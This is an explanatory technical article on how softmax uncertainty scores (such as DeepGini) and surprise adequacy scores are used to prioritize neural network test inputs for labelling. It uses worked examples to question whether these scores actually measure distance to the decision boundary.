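# Uncertainty and surprise scores as proxies for distance to a neural network's decision boundary

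## Decision boundaries, boundary testing and the cost of labels

Testers compute uncertainty and surprise scores for each input to a neural network classifier to guess, before anyone checks the network's answers, which ones are wrong. They usually have far more inputs than they can check, so they check the highest-scoring inputs first. A common justification is that a high score means the input lies near the network's decision boundary, where the answer switches from one class to another, and that errors are concentrated near that boundary.

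A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, using constants that the training process sets from labelled examples, and the last layer produces one number per class. These raw values are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

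$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest $p_j$. People often read these outputs as probabilities, but the formula does not ensure that they are accurate.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) defines the decision boundary between two classes as the set of inputs at which their scores tie. With more than two classes, the tie must be between the two highest scores, because only that tie changes the prediction. Suppose a toy network takes a single number $x$ and classifies it as "low" or "high", and training leaves it with a constant logit of 0 for "low" and a logit of $x - 1$ for "high". At $x = 3$ the logits are 0 and 2, softmax turns them into 0.12 and 0.88, and the prediction is "high". At $x = 1$ both logits are 0 and both softmax outputs are 0.5, so this point is the decision boundary. The boundary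 is a single point here because the input is a single number. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, so the boundary of a network that classifies such images is a curved surface in a 3,072-dimensional space.

### Boundary testing in ordinary software

Software engineers have long tested programs at boundaries. Suppose a program must charge the adult fare from the age of 18. A tester who can run only two tests should use the ages 17 and 18. If the programmer has typed "age > 18" instead of "age ≥ 18", the test at 18 fails, whereas tests at 5 and 40 pass despite the error.

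Boundary testing works because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. Hamburg and Roman (2025) write in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* that programmers tend to set a boundary slightly too high or too low, or to leave it out. Their example is a login name that needs at least six characters. A programmer can correctly write the check for a name that is too short in two ways (length ≤ 5 or length < 6), and choosing a wrong comparison operator in either gives ten incorrect versions in all. Tests at 5 and 6 expose eight of them. Adding tests at 4 and 7 exposes the other two, "length = 5" and "length ≠ 6". Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020) recount in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* that early studies cast doubt on whether boundary testing was better than random testing, but later ones found that it could detect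 more faults.

Dobslaw and colleagues also describe boundary testing in terms that apply to neural networks. A program has an expected boundary, set by its specification, and an actual boundary, set by its code. Boundary testing checks whether the two coincide. For instance, one function in the Julia programming language's date library returns the latest date that the date type is meant to hold. They found that the library also accepts the following day, and that it changes the day of a date in a later year from 31 to 28 without an error message.

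A network that reads handwritten digits has no expected boundary to test against, because nobody has written down where the 5s end and the 6s begin. If anyone could, an ordinary program would do the job. In *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu and Bayley (2021) start from this difficulty, that machine learning applications lack precise specifications and the borders between their classes are often unknown. A second obstacle is that images do not come in an order, as whole numbers do. Hamburg and Roman confine their method to ordered values, and they note that it does not readily apply when behaviour depends on several variables at once.

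Testers can still search for the boundary directly. Zhu and Bayley look for pairs of inputs that lie within a chosen small distance of each other but that the classifier puts in different classes. Enough of these pairs map the boundary to within that distance. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) describes a tool called Mimicry, which generates images and adjusts them until the predicted class probabilities balance, for example until the network rates a digit as equally likely to be a 5 or a 6. Both methods find where the network's prediction changes, but a person still has to look at the images to judge where it should change.

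### The learned boundary and the true one

Suppose the correct label in the toy example is "high" for every input above 0. The true boundary, which separates the inputs by their correct labels, is then at 0, but the network's learned boundary is at 1. The network misclassifies inputs between 0 and 1.

| Input $x$ | Correct class | Prediction | Distance to learned boundary | Softmax output for the prediction |
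|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | low | low | 3 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | high | low (wrong) | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | high | low (wrong) | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | high | high | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The model misclassifies 0.01, which is 0.99 away from the learned boundary at 1, but correctly classifies 1.5, which is only 0.5 away. So closeness to the learned boundary is neither necessary nor sufficient for error. The correct answer changes at 0, so a tester who knew the rule would test around there. Ranking inputs by closeness to the learned boundary would instead make the tester start at 1 and reach 0.01 after nearly every other error.

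The intuition behind the scores holds in a weaker form. If better training moves the learned boundary from 1 to 0.1, every error in this example lies within 0.1 of it, and a tester who labels only nearby inputs misses none. But if inputs are equally common on both sides, half of those labels go to inputs just above 0.1, which are as close as the errors but which the network classifies correctly. Catching every error this way also depends on having one true boundary and one learned boundary, close together. In thousands of dimensions, a network can put a cluster of inputs in the wrong class, and the inputs in the middle of that cluster may be far from any place where the prediction changes.

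### Three spaces in which to measure distance

"Distance to the boundary" also needs a space to be a distance in. The most literal choice is the space of inputs. The input margin is the size of the smallest change $\delta$ that brings an input $x$ to a tie between its predicted class $i$ and some other class $j$:

$$\min \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f_i(x + \delta) = f_j(x + \delta)$$

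Here $f_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, and the double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The distance depends on the norm. For example, a change of 3 to one pixel and 4 to another has size 5 under the Euclidean norm, but size 4 under the norm that counts only the largest single change. Mouton reports that researchers consider exact measurement intractable because the boundaries of deep networks are curved, irregular and high-dimensional, so they use approximations.

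The second choice is feature space, the space of activations in a hidden layer, usually the one before the output. Distances there take less computation to work with and arguably better reflect what the network treats as similar, but their scale is arbitrary. Mouton relays a demonstration in which multiplying one layer's weights by a large constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies every distance in the hidden layer by that constant. Comparing distances between layers or networks therefore requires normalizing them first.

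Third, margins can be measured in the network's outputs. The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits, and the probability margin is the gap between the two largest softmax outputs. Both take one run of the network to compute, and both are zero exactly on the decision boundary. Away from the boundary, they may not reflect the input margin. If the toy network's logits were 0 and $10(x - 1)$, its boundary would still be at 1 and every input margin would be unchanged, but the softmax output for the wrong answer at 0.01 would rise from 0.73 to 0.99995.

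Rescaling of that kind doesn't change how inputs rank within one network, at least when there are two classes, but uneven slopes can. Suppose two inputs have logit margins of 2 and 4. If the margin shrinks by 1 per unit of distance around the first input and by 8 per unit around the second, the boundary is 2 units from the first and half a unit from the second, so the input with the larger margin is closer to the boundary.

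This is easy to overlook because, as Mouton complains, the literature uses "margin" for all three quantities interchangeably. Recent work on testing shows the effect. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes a probability margin and states that a smaller value implies an input closer to the decision boundary. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) treats the tests near the decision boundary and the tests with the highest uncertainty score as the same tests. Both papers infer closeness in input space directly from the network's outputs, and that inference needs evidence.

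### Why labels are scarce, and what test prioritization does

Uncertainty and surprise scores matter mainly because testers cannot afford to label every input with its correct class. Inputs are usually plentiful, since cameras and sensors produce them by the million, but people have to supply the labels. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* that if a program could supply correct labels automatically, nobody would need the network. Feng and colleagues cite the image collection ImageNet, which took more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries about nine years to label. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* that several annotators often have to cross-check each label, and that in fields such as medical diagnosis they need specialist knowledge.

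Running the network, by contrast, costs next to nothing, so a tester can run it on every unlabelled input and examine the outputs before deciding how to spend the labelling budget. Putting the inputs in a good order is called test prioritization. Its formal definition, which comes from ordinary software testing, is to find the order of a test set that maximizes a reward, where the reward is higher the earlier the faults turn up. For a classifier, a fault is a misclassified input.

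Computing this reward requires the labels, so the tester has to sort the inputs by a score that does not use them. Suppose a set of 10,000 inputs contains 500 errors and the budget covers 1,000 labels. Labelling at random finds about 50 of the errors, while labelling in a perfect order finds all 500. An order is also more flexible than a fixed selection, because the tester can stop at any point and will already have labelled the most suspicious inputs.

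### Scoring a ranking

The standard measure of a ranking is APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. Picture a graph with the share of inputs labelled so far along the bottom and the share of errors found so far up the side. APFD is the area under that curve. For $n$ inputs of which $k$ are errors, with the $i$-th error at position $o_i$ in the order,

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i o_i}{kn} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

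Suppose 10 inputs include two errors, at positions 1 and 4. The positions sum to 5, so APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. The best possible order puts the errors at positions 1 and 2 and gives 0.90. In a random order, the average position of an error is 5.5, so the average APFD is 0.50, as it is for any number of inputs and errors.

The best possible value is 0.90 rather than 1 because the maximum APFD depends on the network's error rate. If all $k$ errors are ranked first, they occupy positions 1 to $k$, which average $(k+1)/2$. Substituting this gives a maximum of $1 - k/2n$, or $1 - e/2$ if $e$ is the error rate. The worst order gives $e/2$. The same APFD can therefore mean very different things for different networks. The networks that Liu and colleagues test include one that is 99.2% accurate on handwritten digits and another that is 54.8% accurate on a 200-class image set. Their maximum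 APFDs are 0.996 and 0.774, so an APFD of 0.774 would be a perfect ranking for the second network and a fairly mediocre one for the first.

AUROC removes this dependence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error stands ahead of a randomly chosen correct input, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. To get it from the positions, count the correct inputs that stand ahead of each error. The total is the sum of the positions minus $k(k+1)/2$, out of $k(n-k)$ possible pairs. Writing the sum in terms of APFD and simplifying gives

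$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{\text{APFD} - 0.5}{1 - e}$$

For the ten inputs above, this is 0.5 + 0.30/0.80 = 0.875. Counting pairs directly gives the same value, because the first error ranks ahead of all eight correct inputs and the second ahead of six, for 14 of 16 pairs.

The conversion is necessary because authors use the name APFD for different quantities. Feng and colleagues rescale it so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1. The result is $(\text{APFD} - e/2)/(1 - e)$, which equals AUROC. Byun and colleagues instead divide the area under the curve by the area under the ideal curve. In their example, 5 of 20 inputs are errors, the two areas are 83 and 90, and the score is 92.2%. The same ranking has an unscaled APFD of 0.805 and an AUROC of 0.907. A random order of those 20 inputs would average 58% on their measure, so a score above 50% may be no better than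 random.

In the line example, suppose test inputs are spread evenly from −4 to 6, with the true boundary at 0 and the learned one at 1 as before. One input in ten is then an error. Ranking inputs by exact distance to the learned boundary gives an AUROC of 0.94, even though closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for error, because most correct inputs are far from that boundary. If instead all the correct inputs fall between 1 and 1.5, with the error rate still one in ten and the errors still spread between 0 and 1, AUROC drops to 0.25, worse than the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. The network, its boundary and the ranking rule are the same in both cases. How useful distance is therefore depends on where the inputs lie, even when distance is measured perfectly.

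### Three families of scores

Testers use imperfect scores as proxies for distance to the decision boundary, and these come in three main families. Uncertainty scores, such as DeepGini, use the network's softmax outputs for an input. Surprise scores compare the activations an input produces inside the network with those produced by the training data; Dobslaw and colleagues mention them as a way to find images that exercise the classification boundaries. Disagreement scores measure how much the prediction varies across several models, across runs with random neurons switched off (dropout), or across copies of the network saved during training, as in the method of Liu and colleagues. *TopoMap* (2025) lists neuron coverage as a further group, but coverage measures how much of a network's internals the tests exercise, not how near an input is to a decision boundary.

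Researchers dispute whether any of these scores tracks distance to the decision boundary. They also dispute how well the scores predict misclassification, which is a separate question because a score could do either without the other. A third dispute concerns confident errors, in which a network gives a high softmax output to the wrong class. Li and colleagues argue that scores built on confusion between classes overlook these errors. The last dispute is over what a tester who has labelled the highest-ranked inputs may claim about the rest in a safety argument.

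## The case for softmax uncertainty

Guessing which predictions are wrong takes the least computation when the guess uses numbers the network already produces. Suppose its softmax outputs are 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog" on one photograph, and 0.51 and 0.49 on another. A tester with time to check only one should choose the second. Uncertainty scores extend this idea to any number of classes. *RiskBlend* (2026) describes a method for ranking test inputs by several signals at once, and still uses DeepGini, the uncertainty score that Feng and colleagues proposed, as a baseline.

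### DeepGini's two draws from a bag

Feng and colleagues treat the softmax outputs as the contents of a bag. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.1, the bag holds 90% triangles and 10% circles. Someone draws a shape, puts it back and draws again. The two shapes match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the bag is half triangles and half circles, they match with probability 0.5. A purer bag gives matching draws more often, and Feng and colleagues take purity as a sign that the network's prediction is correct. Their score is the probability that the two draws differ:

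$$\xi = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j^2$$

The name comes from Gini impurity, the same formula in decision-tree learning, where it measures how mixed a group of examples is.

They also prove that the score has a single peak, where all the outputs are equal. The outputs must sum to one, so the proof uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to maximize the score under that constraint. Setting the derivative for each class to zero gives $-2p_j + \lambda = 0$. Every $p_j$ therefore equals $\lambda/2$, and since they sum to one, each equals $1/C$. The second derivatives are all −2, so this point is a maximum, and the score there is $1 - 1/C$.

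The worked example has four inputs and three classes. Input A has outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and a score of 0.62, B has (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and 0.34, C has (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and 0.54, and D has (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and 0.64. The tester labels the inputs from highest score to lowest, in the order D, A, C, B.

### The link to active learning

This derivation doesn't involve a decision boundary. Feng and colleagues introduce the boundary when they discuss retraining the network on the inputs that DeepGini ranks highest. They attribute the benefit of retraining to active learning, in which the learning algorithm picks the examples that a person labels next. They write that active learning prioritizes tests near the decision boundary, which they take to be the tests the network is least certain how to label.

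*A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) gave the name "uncertainty sampling" to the practice of labelling the least certain examples. Lewis and Gale wanted classifiers to pick out newswire headlines on a given subject, such as bonds or Ireland, from a collection of 319,463. The subjects were rare, which makes random labelling wasteful. If one text in 1,000 is on the subject, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none. Lewis and Gale trained a classifier on three headlines on the subject. They looked up the labels of the four headlines whose estimated probability of being on the subject was closest to 0.5, retrained, and repeated this 249 times. The method needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random sampling to be equally effective.

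Their classifier had two classes, on the subject or off it, so a headline with a probability of 0.5 was exactly on the decision boundary. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, which Feng and colleagues cite, Settles (2009) makes the same connection for linear classifiers, whose boundary is a straight line or a flat plane. With one such classifier, the support vector machine, researchers can choose to label the input nearest the boundary. Settles calls this analogous to uncertainty sampling with logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities.

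For a linear classifier with two classes, uncertainty and distance rank inputs in the same order. The logit margin of an input $x$ is $|w \cdot x + b|$, where training sets $w$ and $b$, and the distance from $x$ to the boundary is that margin divided by the length of $w$. This length is the same for every input, so dividing by it doesn't change the order. In a deep network, the slope of the margin can vary between inputs, which can make the two rankings differ. The equivalence that Feng and colleagues borrow from active learning therefore does not automatically carry over to deep networks.

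Active learning also has a different aim from testing. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, point out that someone choosing training examples mainly wants inputs that the existing training data represent poorly, whether or not the network misclassifies them. Lewis and Gale connect uncertainty sampling to errors by comparing it to training on misclassified examples, except that without labels the classifier itself has to predict which examples those are. Test prioritization relies on the same prediction. Lewis and Gale also warn that a single classifier can underestimate the true uncertainty.

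### Four scores that agree on two classes

Testers can choose among DeepGini and three other scores that use only the softmax outputs. Here $p_{(1)}$ denotes the largest output and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest.

- One minus the maximum output is $1 - p_{(1)}$. Weiss and Tonella call it "vanilla softmax", and Settles calls sampling by it "least confident".
- The probability margin is $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$, and the tester labels the smallest margins first.
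- Entropy is $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$. It is zero when one class has the whole output, and it peaks when all the outputs are equal.

Feng and colleagues regard entropy as almost equivalent to their own score and prefer squares because they take less computation than logarithms.

With two classes, all four scores rank inputs in the same order. The second output is one minus the first, so each score depends only on $p = p_{(1)}$. The Gini score becomes $2p(1-p)$ and the probability margin becomes $2p - 1$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the margin grows and the other three scores fall. In Weiss and Tonella's results for a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, all four scores have the same APFD, 73.52% on ordinary reviews and 68.93% on a set that includes corrupted ones.

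*RiskBlend* adds that two-class DeepGini is equivalent to a monotonic transformation of the distance from the decision boundary, so one always falls as the other rises. This is true if the distance is the probability margin $m$, because the Gini score equals $(1 - m^2)/2$. It is also true for distance in input space if the classifier is linear, but it doesn't follow for a neural network.

### Where the scores part with more classes

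With three or more classes the scores can disagree, although they all rank Feng and colleagues' four inputs in the order D, A, C, B. For example, a five-class network might give input E outputs of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), where the zeros are rounded because softmax never gives exactly zero. E is on the decision boundary because its two highest classes tie. Input F, with outputs of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), is off the boundary.

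| Score | E, on the boundary | F, off the boundary | Labelled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini score | 0.50 | 0.60 | F |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 1.23 | F |
| One minus the maximum output | 0.50 | 0.40 | E |
| Probability margin | 0 | 0.50 | E |

The Gini score and entropy both rise when the output outside the top class is spread over many classes, even though this brings the input no closer to a tie. For example, suppose a ten-class network gives the top class an output of 0.7 and the other nine share the remaining 0.3 equally. The Gini score is exactly 0.50, the same as for E, although the top output is 21 times each of the others.

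Part of the reason is that DeepGini has a single peak, as Feng and colleagues prove, where all the outputs are equal. The decision boundary requires a tie only between the top two classes. With three classes, the possible outputs form a triangle with one corner for each class, and the decision boundary is three lines running from the centre to the midpoints of the sides. The Gini score falls from 0.67 at the centre to 0.50 at the midpoints, whereas the probability margin is zero all along the lines. Settles maps three of the scores over the same triangle and observes that entropy does not favour inputs for which only one class is very unlikely. One minus the maximum output and the probability margin do favour them, as long as the other two classes are close.

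*Multi-Class Active Learning for Image Classification* (Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos, 2009) illustrates this objection to entropy with a ten-class example. The classifier gives two classes similar, high probabilities for one input. For another, it clearly favours one class but gives small probabilities to many others. The second input has the higher entropy (1.69 against 1.34), so selecting by entropy favours it even though its class is clearer. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the influence of "unimportant classes" and use the probability margin instead. Settles reports that experiments comparing these scores in active learning have given mixed results, but suggests that the probability margin is better suited than entropy to reducing classification errors.

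Of the four scores, only the probability margin always ranks inputs on the decision boundary first. One minus the maximum output can rank an input off the boundary above one on it. For example, a third five-class input, G, has outputs of (0.4, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) and scores 0.6, above E's 0.5, even though its margin of 0.25 puts it off the boundary.

Rescaling the logits can also reverse a ranking when there are more than two classes. Doubling every logit squares the softmax outputs and then divides them by their sum. E's outputs stay at 0.5 and 0.5. F's become (0.9, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025), and its Gini score drops from 0.60 to 0.19. E now ranks ahead of F, although the predictions and the decision boundary are unchanged.

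### From outputs to the chance of error

A tester looking for errors may not care whether a score tracks the boundary. The expected number of errors in a batch is the sum of each input's probability of error, so the best ranking orders inputs by that probability. Similarly, *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) proves that the best rule for a system that must accept or reject each prediction is to reject those whose probability of error exceeds some threshold. This probability is unknown in practice, so the case for softmax uncertainty depends on how well the softmax outputs can stand in for it.

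If the outputs were the true class probabilities, one minus the maximum output, $1 - p_{(1)}$, would be the ideal score, because it would equal the network's chance of error. As Granese and colleagues note, the Gini score is instead the chance of error for a classifier that picks its answer at random in proportion to the outputs. A real network always picks the class with the largest output. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, random answers would be wrong 18% of the time, but the network would be wrong only 10% of the time.

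If the softmax outputs were accurate, the network would misclassify inputs like E 50% of the time, inputs like F 40% and inputs like G 60%. The Gini score ranks F ahead of E, although inputs like F would be misclassified less often. The probability margin ranks E, which is on the boundary, ahead of G, which is not, although inputs like G would be misclassified more often. So with more than two classes, ranking inputs by closeness to the decision boundary can differ from ranking them by chance of error, even if the softmax outputs are perfectly accurate.

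What Granese and colleagues offer in support of the Gini score is a pair of limits on the true chance of error, $P_e$. If $g$ is the sum of the squared outputs, so that the Gini score is $1 - g$, then

$$(1 - \sqrt{g}) - \Delta \;\le\; P_e \;\le\; (1 - g) + \Delta$$

Here $\Delta = 2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the softmax outputs are from the true class probabilities. When the two match, $\Delta$ is zero and the Gini score is an upper limit on the chance of error. For F, the chance of error then has limits of 0.37 and 0.60, and its true value is 0.40.

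The limits widen quickly once the outputs are inaccurate. Suppose the true class probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 but the network outputs 0.9 and 0.1. $\Delta$ is then about 0.60, and the limits only place the chance of error, which is really 0.2, between 0 and 0.78. When $\Delta$ is above 1, the limits are useless. Granese and colleagues expect $\Delta$ to be small for a network that generalizes well, and they derive a guarantee from the average cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the output for the correct class. To guarantee that $\Delta$ is below 1 for at least 90% of inputs, that average has to be below 0.0125. Even a network that always gave the correct class an output of 0.98 would have an average of 0.020, which is too high. The theorem explains why high Gini scores should go with errors when the outputs are nearly accurate, but it guarantees very little about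 a typical network.

### What the tester needs, and what has to be true

The practical case for these scores is stronger. Each score takes one run of the network per input and some arithmetic on the class probabilities. The tester doesn't need the training data or access to the hidden layers, so the scores work even on a supplier's network that exposes only class probabilities. In Weiss and Tonella's timings, ranking a test set of handwritten digits took about one second with each of the four softmax scores and 1,060 seconds with a surprise score that compares each input's activations with those of the training data. The tester also doesn't need a collection of known errors, which would be required to train a second model to recognize misclassified inputs. Granese and colleagues point out that an accurate network is unlikely to produce enough errors for that training.

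The scores require softmax outputs. *TopoMap* notes that this limits them to classifiers, so they cannot rank inputs to a network that predicts a quantity such as a steering angle.

Weiss and Tonella confirmed that DeepGini beats random ordering but found no statistically significant differences among the softmax scores, so the choice among the four seems to matter less in practice than the examples above might suggest. All four depend on the assumption that softmax outputs rank inputs by their chance of error. Poor calibration, the mismatch between outputs and actual accuracy, harms this ranking only when it changes the order. Suppose a two-class network gives an output of 0.99 to predictions that are correct 80% of the time, and 0.9 to predictions that are correct 60% of the time. The network is badly overconfident, but ranking by its outputs still puts the riskier predictions first.

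Softmax scores can rank inputs in the wrong order. In the toy network from the previous section, every softmax score ranks the correct answer at 1.5 as more suspicious than the wrong answer at 0.01. Feng and colleagues concede that their assumption is "not necessarily true", but defend it on the grounds that DeepGini finds many errors, though not all, earlier than the coverage-based methods they compared it with.

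## The case for surprise relative to the training data

A network can give a softmax output close to 1 for an input that is unlike anything in its training data. Suppose the toy network from the first section, which classifies numbers as "low" or "high", was trained on inputs between −4 and 6. At $x = 100$ its logits are 0 and 99, so its softmax output for "high" is within $10^{-40}$ of 1. Every softmax uncertainty score would put this input at the end of the labelling list, even though the training data contain nothing near 100. A tester who compared the input with the training data would label it early.

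Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed scores that make this comparison. They argue that a network is more likely to make errors on unfamiliar inputs. Training adjusts the network to answer well on the training examples, but does not correct its answers on inputs unlike any of them. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023), in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, extended the experiments to more datasets and larger networks.

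The scores use activations inside the network, which can differ sharply between inputs even when the outputs barely differ. The toy network's softmax outputs at $x = 6$ and $x = 100$ differ by less than 0.01. But if the activation of one of its hidden neurons rises linearly with $x$, its value at 100 is far above any it reached in training.

### Activation traces

An input's activation trace is the list of values that a chosen set of neurons produces when the network processes that input. For a hidden layer with 128 neurons, each trace is a list of 128 numbers, or a point in 128-dimensional space. The tester stores the traces of all the training inputs, then measures how far a new input's trace departs from them.

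For a classifier, Kim and colleagues compare a new input's trace only with the traces of training inputs that the network puts in the same class. If a network classifies a photograph of a dog as "cat", the photograph's trace may be similar to others in the whole training set, which contains many dogs, but unlike those of the training images that the network classifies as cats. The grouping depends on the network's predictions, so the tester needs the training inputs but not their labels.

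### LSA and MDSA measure rarity

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy, or LSA, is high when few training traces lie near the new one. It relies on kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped bump on each training trace and averages the bumps into a smooth surface. The surface is high where training traces are common and low where they are rare. If $a(x)$ is the trace of input $x$, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training inputs in its predicted class, then

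$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_H\big(a(x) - a(x_i)\big), \qquad \text{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat{f}(x)$$

Here $K_H$ is the bump, and the bandwidth $H$ sets its width. For example, suppose a trace is a single number, the training traces are at 0 and 1, and each bump is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. A new trace at 0.5 has a density of 0.35 and an LSA of 1.0. A new trace at 4 has a density of 0.0023 and an LSA of 6.1.

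Mahalanobis distance-based surprise adequacy (MDSA) replaces the individual traces with their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $C$, which records how much each neuron's activation varies and which neurons vary together.

$$\text{MDSA}(x) = \sqrt{(a(x) - \mu)^\top C^{-1} (a(x) - \mu)}$$

The extended study prints $C$ in place of $C^{-1}$, but Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their activations have a correlation of 0.9. The traces (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their MDSA values are 1.0 and 4.5, because one neuron is rarely high while the other is low.

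LSA and MDSA are each computed from the training traces of only one class. Suppose class A's traces centre on 0, class B's on 4, and the boundary is halfway between, at 2. An input at 1 is then one unit from the boundary. If B's traces move to centre on 2, the boundary moves to 1 and the input is on it, but its LSA and MDSA, computed from class A's traces, stay the same.

For the same reason, both scores work on networks that have no decision boundary, where surprise can only mean unfamiliarity. Kim and colleagues applied them to two networks that predict a car's steering angle from camera images and so have no softmax scores. They altered road images in ways such as rotating, blurring or shifting them, and found that images with higher LSA and MDSA tended to be harder for a person to recognize.

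### DSA brings in another class

Distance-based surprise adequacy, or DSA, does involve a rival class. The tester computes it in three steps:

1. Among the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as the new input $x$, find the one with the nearest trace. Call it $x_a$, and call its distance from $x$ $\text{dist}_a$.
2. Among the training inputs that the network puts in any other class, find the one whose trace is nearest to that of $x_a$. Call it $x_b$, and call its distance from $x_a$ $\text{dist}_b$.
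3. Divide $\text{dist}_a$ by $\text{dist}_b$.

Kim and colleagues write that comparing these distances gives "a sense of how close to the class boundary the new inputs are". They posit that inputs nearer to class boundaries are more surprising and more valuable as tests. *MetaSel* (2025), which proposes a method for choosing tests for fine-tuned networks, also states that DSA prioritizes inputs near decision boundaries. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DSA only as a Euclidean distance that quantifies surprise relative to the training data.

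A small example shows why Zhang and colleagues' description is safer. The traces lie on a line, with one training trace for class A at 0, one for class B at 4, and the decision boundary at 2. The network puts every input below 2 in class A, so $\text{dist}_b$ is always 4.

| Trace of the new input | Distance to A's trace | DSA | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 |
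| 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.475 | 0.1 |
| −3 | 3 | 0.75 | 5 |

The inputs at 1 and −1 have the same DSA, although −1 is three times as far from the boundary. The input at −3 has a higher DSA than the one at 1.9, although it is 50 times as far from the boundary. Between 0 and 2, DSA rises as the input approaches the boundary, so the claim holds for inputs that move from their own class towards another, but not for inputs that move in the opposite direction. In 128 dimensions, an input can move away from its nearest training trace in many directions that don't lead towards another class.

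The denominator carries some information about the boundary. If class A has a second training trace at −6, an input at −6.5 has a DSA of 0.5/10 = 0.05, and an input at 0.5 has a DSA of 0.5/4 = 0.125. Both are half a unit from their nearest training trace, and the one nearer to class B has the higher score. But $\text{dist}_b$ starts from the training trace, not from the new input, so it is the same for inputs at 1 and −1. Measuring from the new input to the nearest class B trace would give 3 and 5.

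DSA also depends on how many training inputs lie near the boundary. If the training set gains a class A trace at 1.5 and the boundary stays at 2, the DSA of the input at 1.9 falls from 0.475 to 0.4/2.5 = 0.16. The input at −1 has a higher DSA, 0.25, although it is 30 times as far from the boundary. The input at 1.9 has a low DSA because it is close to a training input, even though it is also close to the boundary.

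In the extended study, Kim and colleagues measured how similarly LSA, DSA and MDSA rank the same inputs, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On a network that classifies images of street-view house numbers, all three pairs had correlations of at least 0.85. On a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, LSA and MDSA had a correlation of 0.85, but DSA had a correlation of only 0.10 with LSA and 0.23 with MDSA. LSA and DSA would rank inputs similarly if both closely tracked distance to the decision boundary, so at least one of them does not track it closely on the CIFAR-10 network.

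### How much surprise a test should have

Kim and colleagues hold that a good test input should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising", so even if surprise predicts errors, the most surprising inputs are not necessarily the best ones to label first. Very familiar inputs are unlikely to expose errors, and extremely unfamiliar ones may never occur in use. Their example of an extremely unfamiliar input is a picture of a traffic sign given to a network that classifies photographs of animals. The picture would have a high surprise score, but a label for it would be of little use because the network could not give a correct answer.

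Ranking inputs by surprise alone is therefore risky when the unlabelled set includes irrelevant ones, because these may fill the top of the list. Neither study gives a general rule for how surprising an input can be and still be useful. The limit depends on the inputs the network will receive in use, which the scores do not consider.

Kim and colleagues handle this with surprise coverage, which measures a whole set of tests rather than a single input. The tester chooses a lower and an upper limit for the score, divides that range into equal intervals, and counts the share of intervals that contain at least one test input. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is divided into four intervals. Four inputs with scores of 0.90, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.98 all fall in one interval, so coverage is 25%. Four inputs with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 each fall in a different interval, so coverage is 100%, although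 their average surprise is lower.

In the extended study, Kim and colleagues divided DSA values from 0 to 2 into 1,000 intervals for a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The 10,000 standard test images covered 46.0% of the intervals, a share called surprise coverage. Adding 1,000 deliberately altered images from each of five methods raised it to 74.2%. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate above a threshold, rose only from 66.2% to 69.9%. Surprise coverage therefore responds more to new kinds of input, but its value depends on limits that the researchers set by hand. It also doesn't identify wrong answers, so these results don't establish whether high coverage is evidence of adequate testing.

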